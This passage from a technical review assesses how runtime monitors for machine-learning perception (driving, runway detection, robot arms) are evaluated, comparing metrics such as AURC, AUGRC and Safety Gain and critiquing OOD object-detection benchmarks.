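An accepted error requires both a mistake by the model and a miss by the monitor, so selective risk depends on both. Suppose a second model makes only one error in ten, and its monitor again ranks that error fifth. At 80 percent coverage, the risk is again one in eight. The second monitor is much worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.44 against 0.86 for the first, but its model makes fewer errors. Comparing AUROC alone would favour the first system.

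Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used this kind of scoring to compare methods from different research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. Like Guérin and colleagues, they object that researchers present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether a detector can find outliers. Their main metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. They tested on six image collections, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of tissue, with several kinds of change to the images.

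No published method beat the plain softmax score across the whole range. One of these methods, a Mahalanobis detector, was then a leading approach to OOD detection. It measures how far the network's internal activations for an input are from those typical of a class. The table compares this detector with the softmax score on the same type of network, a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

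| Test pictures | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 1.4 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones | 6.9 percent | 8.3 percent |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 7.0 percent | 15.8 percent |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 percent | 21.9 percent |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 percent | 22.2 percent |
| House numbers | 45.6 percent | 47.0 percent |

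The Mahalanobis detector was ahead on two of the three tests with new classes, the only kind of test that most OOD benchmarks include, and behind on all the other tests. The tests with new classes also favoured OOD detectors because they left out the classifier's errors on familiar pictures.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had made the softmax score perform worse. Many top values are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 at the usual precision, so the monitor can't rank them. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with higher precision. Earlier papers that reported beating softmax may therefore have compared against a version weakened by rounding.

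AURC has a flaw of its own, which several of the same researchers later described. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that it gives too much weight to errors the monitor trusts most, since these remain when few other inputs are left. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, and call the result generalized risk. In the example with ten images, it is 10 percent at both 80 and 50 percent coverage, so it doesn't rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Averaged over all coverage levels, it gives a metric called AUGRC:

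AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²,

where a is the model's accuracy and the AUROC is for separating right from wrong answers. The first term is the charge for the monitor's poor ranking, and the second remains even if the ranking is perfect. For the two systems above, AUGRC is 7.5 percent and 5.5 percent, so the more accurate model wins despite its poor monitor. On five of the six collections, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 methods came out on top. The exact order in the 2022 comparison therefore depends on the metric.

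Generalized risk is also closer than selective risk to what a safety case needs. At 36,000 images an hour, a generalized risk of 1 in 10,000 means 3.6 unflagged errors an hour, if the test images resemble those encountered on the road in content and proportions. Selective risk has to be multiplied by coverage before it can be converted to an hourly count. Both measures count dangerous and harmless errors alike.

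### Rejecting pixels in street scenes

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) applied risk and coverage to driving. They used three networks that label every pixel of a street scene: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one built on MobileNet and the other on ResNet. All three had been trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mostly from German cities. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes and three other datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, Audi's A2D2 from south-east Germany, and BDD100K, with images from the United States and Israel.

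Each network gives a pixel 19 scores, one per class. From up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class, the researchers computed the average scores μ and their covariance S, which describes how the scores vary together. A new pixel with scores o then has the Mahalanobis distance

d = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

from the class the network chose. A deviation counts for more if correct pixels of that class rarely vary in that direction. The monitor rejects the pixel if d exceeds the threshold.

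Coverage here is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts. Risk is 1 minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, so it counts both pixels wrongly assigned to a class and pixels of that class that were missed. Henriksson and colleagues set two hypothetical requirements, a risk of at most 15 percent and a coverage of at least 50 percent. Each cell in the table shows the risk before any rejection, followed by the coverage left after rejection has lowered the risk to 15 percent.

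| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 18%, then 99% | 20%, then 98% | 19%, then 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 27%, then 86% | 29%, then 46% | 25%, then 93% |
| A2D2 | 41%, then 0.3% | 47%, then 0.01% | 31%, then 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 53%, then 0.1% | 52%, then 0.1% | 43%, then 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 55%, then 0.2% | 58%, then 0.01% | 43%, then 0.1% |

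Rejection worked well on KITTI-360, whose images are similar to the training data. The ResNet version of DeepLab cut its risk there from 25 to 15 percent by rejecting only 7 percent of the pixels. The monitor was least useful on BDD100K, where the networks made the most errors. All three networks had to reject over 99 percent of the pixels to reach 15 percent risk, and even the best still had a risk of 28.6 percent when it kept half the pixels.

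A vehicle would probably get worse results than these. For each image, the researchers tried 60 thresholds between that image's own smallest and largest distance, which they describe as infeasible on the road. On several test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, as in the example with ten images. Some of the measured risk may come from the data, though, because A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes and some BDD100K cameras don't face forward.

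Coverage also weights all pixels equally. A monitor could reject every pedestrian in an image and still keep more than half of the pixels, because road, buildings and sky fill most of a typical street scene. Henriksson and colleagues caution that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger and only signals that the vehicle should proceed with care.

### Errors that nobody has sampled

Engineers can count wrong predictions only on inputs they have collected and labelled. Guérin and colleagues consider this counting easy because the standard test datasets come with labels. But a low error rate on labelled images is little evidence of how the system will handle objects missing from the dataset. Defenders of OOD detection can argue that an unfamiliarity score needs no labelled errors, so it may give the only warning of such an object.

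Guérin has since co-written a paper that accepts part of this reply. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's scope "purely theoretical", since nobody can know the right answer for every possible input. It treats OOD and OMS monitors as complements. An OOD monitor uses only the input, such as an image's brightness, while an OMS monitor uses the network's internal activity or output. Most published OOD detectors would count as OMS monitors under this definition. The paper tests both kinds on a runway detector and scores them by how much hazard they remove, how much hazard remains and how much operation they prevent.

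The reply is a good reason to keep an OOD detector in the vehicle. It is a weaker reason to score the detector by unfamiliarity when labels are available, because unfamiliarity predicts errors only some of the time. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, compared errors on familiar and unfamiliar data in 264 settings and found higher errors on the unfamiliar data in 153. The comparison requires labels for the unfamiliar data, so engineers can't use it to decide in advance whether a detector will work.

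The reply also assumes that OOD detectors measure unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that most detectors measure either the classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose or how far its internal activity for a new input is from its activity for the training data. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. When they trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, dogs produced much the same activity as cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54. Training with an extra "anything else" class helped only if the examples in that class resembled the unfamiliar objects the classifier met later. They cite autonomous driving as a setting where it is unrealistic to expect this resemblance, because the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

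A better classifier doesn't reliably solve this problem. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. The average AUROC for OOD detection rose with the classifier's accuracy up to 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard version, and then fell slightly. A manufacturer could therefore lower a model's OOD score by retraining it to make fewer errors.

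In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) test for both kinds of failure at once. They accept a prediction only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. They count every accepted OOD input and every accepted mistake on an ID input as an error. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and very different OOD pictures, such as digits and textures, adding the best second score cut AURC from 36.8 to 31.3 percent. With OOD pictures more like the ID ones, AURC fell only from 20.2 to 19.6 percent. Some improvement is built into the metric, because it uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds.

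They also tested thresholds chosen beforehand, setting them with CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar inputs and then switching to handwritten digits. Two thresholds still did better than confidence alone, with an F1 score of 26.0 against 24.4. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, but finding them required labelled digits.

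## Scoring monitors by the hazard they remove: pedestrian braking and runway detection

A monitor tested on wrong predictions gets full credit for flagging errors that would never have hurt anyone, such as a pedestrian falsely detected in a field. A safety case also has to account for what the vehicle does after the flag. To score this, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compares three versions of a vehicle: one that acts on its perception model alone, one that also has the monitor, and an imaginary one whose perception is always right.

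Every moment of a drive earns a safety reward, which is low during a collision, and a mission reward, which is high while the vehicle makes progress. The safety return of an input x is the sum of the safety rewards that follow once the vehicle has received the perception output for x. The mission return is the same sum for mission rewards. Let S(x) and M(x) be the two returns with the model alone, S_m(x) and M_m(x) the returns with the monitor added, and S_ideal(x) the safety return with perfect perception. Then

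Safety Gain = ∫ p(x) [S_m(x) − S(x)] dx

Residual Hazard = ∫ p(x) [S_ideal(x) − S_m(x)] dx

Availability Cost = ∫ p(x) [M(x) − M_m(x)] dx

p(x) is the probability of meeting input x within the operational design domain (ODD), so each integral is an average weighted by how often each input occurs. Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. Their sum is the hazard of the vehicle without a monitor. Availability Cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

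Nobody can calculate these integrals for a real car, because that would require listing every possible input and predicting everything that follows each one. Guerin and colleagues instead approximate the returns and average them over a labelled test set. The result therefore depends heavily on which images people choose for the test set. For example, if a tenth of the images show fog, the result describes a vehicle that spends a tenth of its time in fog.

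### When every error counts the same

The simplest approximation treats all errors alike. The safety return is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor flags it, and 1 otherwise. If e is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, the three measures become

Safety Gain = e × recall

Residual Hazard = e × miss rate

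Availability Cost = (1 − e) × false alarm rate

For example, suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 150 of those and 80 of the other 800. The monitor's recall is 75 percent, its miss rate 25 percent and its false alarm rate 10 percent. The Safety Gain is 0.15, the Residual Hazard 0.05 and the Availability Cost 0.08. If a better model is wrong on only 20 images and the monitor's rates stay the same, the Safety Gain falls to 0.015 and the Residual Hazard to 0.005, so a low Safety Gain can result from a good model as well as from a poor monitor.

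A monitor can also have a positive Safety Gain without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A monitor that flags a quarter of all images at random will catch about a quarter of the errors. One of the monitors scored by Guerin and colleagues seems to do no better than random flagging. It watches the internal activity of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and in a test that included pictures with altered lighting it had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. The first two add up to the classifier's error rate, 32.5 percent. Dividing the Safety Gain by that rate, and the Availability Cost by the 67.5 percent of pictures the classifier got right, shows that the monitor flagged 23 percent of the answers in each group. The paper offers its monitors as examples of scoring rather than as good designs, but the same division is worth doing for any published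 Safety Gain.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues then built a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out in front of it from between parked cars. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks for pedestrians in the camera images. An emergency brake stops the car whenever a pedestrian's bounding box overlaps a fixed danger zone ahead.

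The monitor raises an alarm if the image contrast falls below a threshold, which can happen in fog or when the camera blurs. It also raises an alarm if the boxes in successive frames are inconsistent, for instance when one suddenly appears right in front of the car. Either alarm triggers the emergency brake.

The researchers ran the scene 53 times for 220 frames each and injected twelve kinds of image fault, most at several strengths. The faults included smoke, sun flare, rain, shifted pixels, missing blocks of the image and random noise. The researchers scored the monitor in two ways. The first counts a frame as hazardous if YOLOv5 makes any error in it, whether it misses an object or detects one that isn't there. The second depends only on whether the car hits the pedestrian and how long it keeps moving.

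| What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time in motion | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor was respectable at catching detector errors, but it prevented only half of the collisions, and the car lost 80 percent of its driving time. YOLOv5 made an error in 24.7 percent of frames, and the monitor caught 76 percent of those while flagging 9 percent of the correct frames.

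Most of the time is lost because the simulation ends a run once the emergency brake fires, and the car earns no mission reward for the remaining frames. A false alarm in frame 20 counts as one lost frame when the score counts detector errors, but as 200 when it counts time in motion. The average loss was 176 of the 220 frames, so the monitored car moved for an average of at most 44 frames. Correct flags also stop the car, even when the error was harmless, but they add nothing to the count of detector errors. Since the monitor flagged about a quarter of all frames, few runs could last long.

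The 80 percent figure is probably far too high for a real car that is allowed to recover, since it could drive on after a few seconds. But the other score is too lenient, because it assumes that a false alarm affects only one frame, and no car can brake hard for a single frame and then carry on normally.

The safety figures also rest on few collisions. Without the monitor, 15 percent of the 53 runs, or about eight, ended in a collision. The monitor prevented about four of these. If the eight runs were a random sample, the true share of collisions that the monitor prevents could be anywhere between about 16 and 84 percent.

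The monitor caught three-quarters of the erroneous frames but prevented only half of the collisions, so its misses must have been concentrated in the runs that still ended in a collision. Any alarm would have stopped the car permanently, which means the monitor raised no alarm before the impact in those runs. An average over frames can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish a few misses in every run from an unbroken series of misses in one.

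The simulation may also count collisions as prevented by the monitor when they were avoided by luck. If a false alarm stops the car in frame 20, the car never reaches the pedestrian, and the test records a prevented collision. The simulated car also stops from one frame to the next. A real car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs two seconds and about 14 metres to stop, so a late alarm that prevents a collision in the simulation might not prevent one on the road.

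Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, avoid the problem of lucky stops. They let a neural network drive a simulated car until it crashes, record its actions, and replay the same drive with a monitor that uses a laser scanner. They log every alarm but only let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alarm counts as a false alarm, so a monitor only gets credit for preventing a crash if it reacts to the situation that causes it. They chose two seconds based on the car's top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance.

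This method treats false alarms as harmless. Terrosi and colleagues point out that hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, which they describe as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. The pedestrian simulation also leaves out this risk, because its safety reward depends only on whether the car hits the pedestrian.

The definition of Safety Gain can include such harm, because it compares whole outcomes and becomes negative if the monitor makes things worse. Guerin and colleagues demonstrate this with a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A model labels the ground and proposes landing areas, and a monitor rechecks each area at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

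They tested this on 420 aerial images, most of them with added faults such as fog or motion blur. When they counted only whether the monitor rejected dangerous areas, the Safety Gain was 0.805 and the Residual Hazard was 0.195. When they scored where the drone would land, the Safety Gain was 0.108 and the Residual Hazard was 0.212. The first score excludes false alarms, but a drone may land on a road if a false alarm makes it reject its only good landing area.

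### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the same measures to a camera system that helps an aircraft land. The system first draws a box around the runway, using a small version of YOLOv5 trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested this detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. A box counted as correct only if it reached an intersection over union of 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. Of the boxes the detector drew, 86.9 percent were correct (its precision), and it correctly boxed the runway in 78.1 percent of the images (its recall).

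They placed three monitors in series, so that an image had to pass all of them:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation lie within a fixed range for a normal approach. For instance, the aircraft must be less than three nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than ten degrees. It doesn't look at the image.
- An OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images.
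- An out-of-model-scope monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It rejects the image if the detector's raw outputs for a box fall outside the range recorded for correct boxes in training.

The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. With one runway per image, a recall of 0.781 would mean the detector missed the runway in 21.9 percent of them, so the two figures don't quite agree. The last two columns of the table divide the published values by the base frequencies.

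| Monitors in use | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
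| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. The three monitors' separate Safety Gains add up to 0.127, and their combination has a Safety Gain of 0.097, so they mostly reject different errors. Together they reject about half of the images on which the detector fails, with an Availability Cost of about 0.3.

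The last two columns are less encouraging. The OOD monitor rejected 20 percent of the images the model got wrong and 19 percent of those it got right, so it was hardly better than chance on these images. The ODD monitor did only slightly better. Monitors that reject images more or less at random also tend to reject different ones, so their gains add up even though neither is good at finding errors. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly picked out errors. The model was wrong on 38 percent of the images it rejected, about twice the average.

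Together, the three monitors rejected 41 percent of the images. They caught 48 percent of the errors, compared with the 41 percent that rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. Residual Hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105, mainly because the system processed far fewer images. The detector was wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that the monitors accepted.

The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system from operating outside the conditions it was designed for, not to find errors, and it is debatable whether stopping it there should count against the monitor. Even so, the detector did about as well outside the approved range as inside it, with errors on 22 percent of images outside and 20 percent inside.

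The study also counts errors coarsely. One missing or incorrect box makes the whole image count as an error, and all errors count as equally hazardous. A box that overlaps the runway with an intersection over union of 0.69 counts the same as no box. In a landing system of this type, a later step crops the image around the box and looks for the runway's corners, so a slightly misplaced box might do no harm.

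This way of counting would be even coarser on a city street. If a scene contains 20 objects and the detector has an independent 2 percent chance of getting each one wrong, about 33 percent of images will contain an error. A monitor would score the same for flagging an image in which the detector misplaced a parked car as for flagging one in which it missed a child.

Dario and colleagues also score each image separately, although an aircraft on approach sees the same runway many times. Losing the runway for one frame is probably harmless, but losing it for ten seconds may not be. The braking test shows how much this difference can matter. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical use.

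### What image faults changed

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues changed the test images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. They used five kinds of corruption (brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur), each at three strengths. The ODD monitor can't detect such changes, so they tested only the other two monitors. The detector made more errors under every corruption. The table gives the results for the unaltered images and four of the 15 corruptions.

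| Test images | Hazard without a monitor | OOD: Safety Gain | OOD: Availability Cost | Out-of-model-scope: Safety Gain | Out-of-model-scope: Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Strongest fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Strongest brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
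| Strongest noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

With the strongest noise, the OOD monitor removed all the hazard, while the out-of-model-scope monitor, which did best on ordinary images, removed almost none. This supports keeping an OOD monitor. Dario and colleagues suggest that the noise also disturbs the detector's outputs, which the out-of-model-scope monitor depends on.

But the OOD monitor reached its perfect score by rejecting every noisy image. In the strongest fog, it rejected 95 percent of the images, although the detector was right on 71 percent of them. It also missed some of the degraded images. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected 16 percent of the images the detector got wrong and 22 percent of the ones the detector got right, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

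Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. This is reasonable, but the same rarity reduces the benefit. Suppose one landing image in 1,000 has the strongest noise and the rest are like the unaltered ones. The OOD monitor's overall Safety Gain is then 0.042, compared with 0.041 without any noise, and the monitor still needlessly rejects 15 percent of all images. But a broken camera would produce noise in every frame of a landing, and an average over all images is a poor measure of the monitor's benefit in that landing. A safety case would need both the average and the result for each kind of fault.

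### The choice of reward

In the pedestrian test, the same alarms can score well or badly depending on how the researchers define the rewards. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reports a similar result for a neural-network monitor. Its Availability Cost was 0.05 when every missed object counted and 0.77 when only hazardous misses did, although the monitor also flagged far more images in the second test.

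This flexibility is deliberate. Guerin and colleagues want engineers to state their safety assumptions openly so that others can check whether they fit the vehicle. A plain recall figure also contains an assumption, that all errors are equally bad. But two papers can report Safety Gains for the same monitor based on different rewards, so the number is only useful when the reward is reported with it.

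The value of an alarm also depends on the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robot arms, using monitors meant to detect when a task is going wrong. An alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. The study set the penalty for a reset at 1 and scaled the penalty for time so that a typical successful attempt scores 0.1. It compared each monitor with a robot that has no alarm and resets and tries again only after a failed attempt runs out of time.

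A monitor can raise very few false alarms before they cancel out its savings. In one of the two main tests, about 137 of 1,000 attempts failed. Each failure wastes 220 steps, equivalent to about 0.23 resets, so a monitor that stopped every failure at once would save the equivalent of about 31 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. Just 25 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 2.9 percent, would therefore cancel out the savings. Across both main tests and different assumptions about when the false alarms occur, the limit for such a monitor was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent.

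Real monitors detect some failures late and miss others, so their limits on false alarms are lower. For one monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, the limit was 1.0 percent, but its false alarm rate was 7.3 percent. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 did better. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons that used the usual metrics for detection and timing, including versions of AUROC. In 15 comparisons by cost, none was shown to be better than never intervening.

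The result depended on what an alarm triggered and how often the robot failed. When alarms triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the net loss from using the monitors fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but none showed a clear net benefit in the main tests. One monitor gave a small net benefit with a deliberately weakened robot that failed in 34 percent of its attempts.

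These limits can't be transferred to a car. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the penalties themselves, and a failure in their tests meant only lost time, a reset and another attempt. Missing a pedestrian is far more harmful than stopping unnecessarily, so many more false alarms would be acceptable for each accident prevented. But failures that matter are also much rarer on the road than in these tests, which lowers the limit. A manufacturer would have to estimate both the relative harm and the frequency of such failures before deciding whether a monitor is worth having.

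### Test scenes and real frequencies

All three measures depend on p(x), which none of these experiments measured. Each run of the pedestrian simulation stages one emergency with an injected image fault, so the Residual Hazard of 0.075 is a rate per emergency of this kind. To convert it to collisions per hour, an engineer would need to know how often pedestrians step out in front of the car and how often the camera image is damaged when they do.

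The runway images have a similar weakness. They come from LARD, a public collection made with Google Earth. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped make LARD, write in *LARD 2.0* that the first version sampled aircraft positions in a way that led to unrealistic landings, which makes it hard to assess how a model would perform in real operation. The first version also covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic.

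Their new version is more varied but still doesn't reproduce how often aircraft take each position in real flights. It has ten images for each of three distance segments per runway. It draws positions evenly from the permitted range, so a position at the edge is as likely as one near the middle, which presumably isn't how pilots fly. The software also accepts recorded flight paths, which would bring the test images closer to the positions aircraft actually take.

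Realistic positions wouldn't be enough if the simulated images differed from real ones in ways that affect the detector. Bougacha and colleagues trained the same detector on images from five sources, including two flight simulators. The version trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. A monitor's results could depend on the simulator in the same way.

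Even a perfectly representative test would apply to only one version of the perception model. Terrosi and colleagues trained their driving network further and tested it again with the same monitor. They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, because the remaining hazards were increasingly of a kind the monitor couldn't handle. In some cases, the extra training made the network safer on its own but the complete vehicle less safe. Suppose a car would crash 100 times in a million kilometres without its monitor, and the monitor prevents 90 of those crashes. If retraining reduces the 100 crashes to 40 but the monitor prevents only 20 of them, actual crashes rise from 10 to 20. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure the car and its monitor together again after every update.

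## Counting unknown objects instead of images, boxes or pixels

The runway study counted at most one error per image, which works with one runway in view but not with twenty objects on a street. Research on OOD detection for object detectors usually counts the boxes that the detector outputs. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the benchmark that most of these studies still use in *VOS*. They argued that judging a whole image is too coarse, because one part of it can be unfamiliar while the rest is ordinary. In their example, an object detector trained on driving scenes labels a moose as one of its known classes with high confidence.

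Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) trains an object detector by generating artificial data points at the edge of each known class and training the network to score them as unfamiliar. It generates these points as internal network activity rather than as pictures. Newer methods outperform VOS, but researchers still use the test.

The benchmark's familiar images come from two collections, PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes with ten, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic signs. The OOD images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. Du and colleagues checked by hand that these images contained none of the known classes. If that holds, any label the object detector gives on such an image must be wrong, and nobody has to check the boxes one by one.

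### Objects without boxes

The scoring works as follows:

1. The object detector proposes many boxes for an image, often about a thousand, each with a confidence value.
2. It discards the boxes below a fixed confidence threshold and usually removes duplicates.
3. The OOD detector scores each remaining box for unfamiliarity.
4. The evaluator labels each of these boxes by the origin of its image. A box on a familiar image counts as ID and a box on an OOD image counts as OOD, whatever is inside it.
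5. The evaluator calculates AUROC and FPR95 from the scores and labels.

An unknown object that has no box after the second step gets no score in the third, so it counts toward neither the AUROC nor the FPR95. Du and colleagues treat ID boxes as positive, so their FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD boxes that the OOD detector accepts as ID.

Suppose a set of OOD photographs shows ten unknown objects. The object detector draws boxes around six of them and labels them as cars or pedestrians, and the OOD detector flags four of the six. The miss rate is two in six, or 33 percent. Engineers then retrain the object detector, and it no longer draws the two boxes the OOD detector had accepted. The miss rate falls to zero, but the vehicle now has no record of those two objects. Before the retraining, it had boxes in the right places with the wrong labels, which might have been enough to make it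 brake.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a YOLO model to stop drawing boxes around unknown objects that resemble the known classes. They fine-tuned it with artificial images of such objects, which cut its false boxes on unknown objects by 91 percent in a test with BDD100K. This helps if the aim is to avoid braking for things that are not there. But it also makes the detector more likely to output nothing when an unknown object is lying in the lane, in which case some other part of the vehicle would have to detect the obstacle.

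Scores on the VOS benchmark have risen a lot since 2022. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares older methods with a new one, PLUM. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, trained on BDD100K. SAFE is Wilson and colleagues' detector, the source of the argument for FPR95.

| Method | MS-COCO: AUROC | MS-COCO: OOD boxes missed | OpenImages: AUROC | OpenImages: OOD boxes missed |
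|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.759 | 80.8% | 0.771 | 79.0% |
| VOS | 0.865 | 45.9% | 0.887 | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 0.920 | 23.9% | 0.953 | 14.0% |
| PLUM | 0.951 | 24.4% | 0.975 | 13.9% |

PLUM measures how far the network's activity inside a box is from its activity for the known classes. It then ranks this distance only against familiar boxes of similar size, and it ranks boxes that touch the edge of the image separately from those that don't. Lee and colleagues introduced this grouping because a single threshold treats boxes unevenly. On BDD100K, a threshold that flagged about 5 percent of all familiar boxes flagged anywhere from 0 to 36.6 percent of them, depending on the group. The rate was much too high for some small boxes and some boxes at the image border. With PLUM, the range was 2.6 to 5.8 percent. A pooled false alarm rate of 5 percent can therefore hide a much higher rate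 for small boxes, which in a driving scene often contain distant cars and pedestrians.

An OOD detector set to flag 5 percent of familiar boxes would wrongly flag about 10,300 of the 206,339 in the BDD100K test. The two OOD collections together have only 3,694 boxes, so the false alarms would outnumber the correct flags even if the detector caught every OOD box.

### Wrong labels on both sides

The benchmark only works if its OOD images contain no known objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) rechecked the images and found people, or parts of people, in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. Both are PASCAL-VOC classes. The tables were easy to overlook because the existing labels covered the spoons, glasses and food on them but not the tables themselves. If the object detector correctly boxes such a table and the OOD detector correctly accepts it, the benchmark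 counts a miss.

He and colleagues also found known objects in the OOD test sets. They conclude that such flaws severely distort the published results and account for part of the high error rates. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), which uses a large segmentation model to check whether each box contains an object of the named class, gives an example. The benchmark required a flag for every box on one image, although the image clearly showed a bottle, another PASCAL-VOC class.

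Boxes on familiar images can be wrong too, but the benchmark treats them all as correct and counts any rejection as a false alarm. At the setting where *SAM3-O2D2* rejected 5.00 percent of the boxes on familiar images, 4.73 percentage points were object detector errors, such as a wrong class or an empty box. The other 0.27 points were real objects that the segmentation model failed to confirm. About 95 percent of the false alarms were therefore bad boxes that the method was right to reject. The conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions thus also applies to single boxes.

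The familiar and OOD images also come from different collections, which differ in camera, framing and subject as well as in the objects they show. To test whether PLUM reacts to these differences, Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background in both kinds of image and calculated the AUROC for telling the two apart. The AUROC should be 0.5 if PLUM's score depends only on objects. It was within 0.06 of 0.5 for three of the four pairs of collections but reached 0.735 for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, so part of PLUM's success on that pair came from recognising the collection. They also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from MS-COCO.

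### The FindMeIfYouCan test

Montoya and colleagues counted the OOD images in which the detector produced no box above the confidence threshold. For a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, these were 36 percent of the MS-COCO images and 27 percent of the OpenImages images. For one trained on BDD100K, they were 45 and 59 percent. The published AUROC for BDD100K and OpenImages therefore covers only about 41 percent of the OOD images in that test.

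An object detector learns to box its own classes and ignore everything else, so a detector trained on street scenes is working correctly if it outputs no boxes for a photograph of a sandwich. But a car has to avoid an unknown object in its lane, so ignoring the object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it.

To measure both kinds of failure, Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known classes and compared the boxes with the hand-drawn labels of the unknown objects. They sorted the images by how much the unknown objects resemble the known ones:

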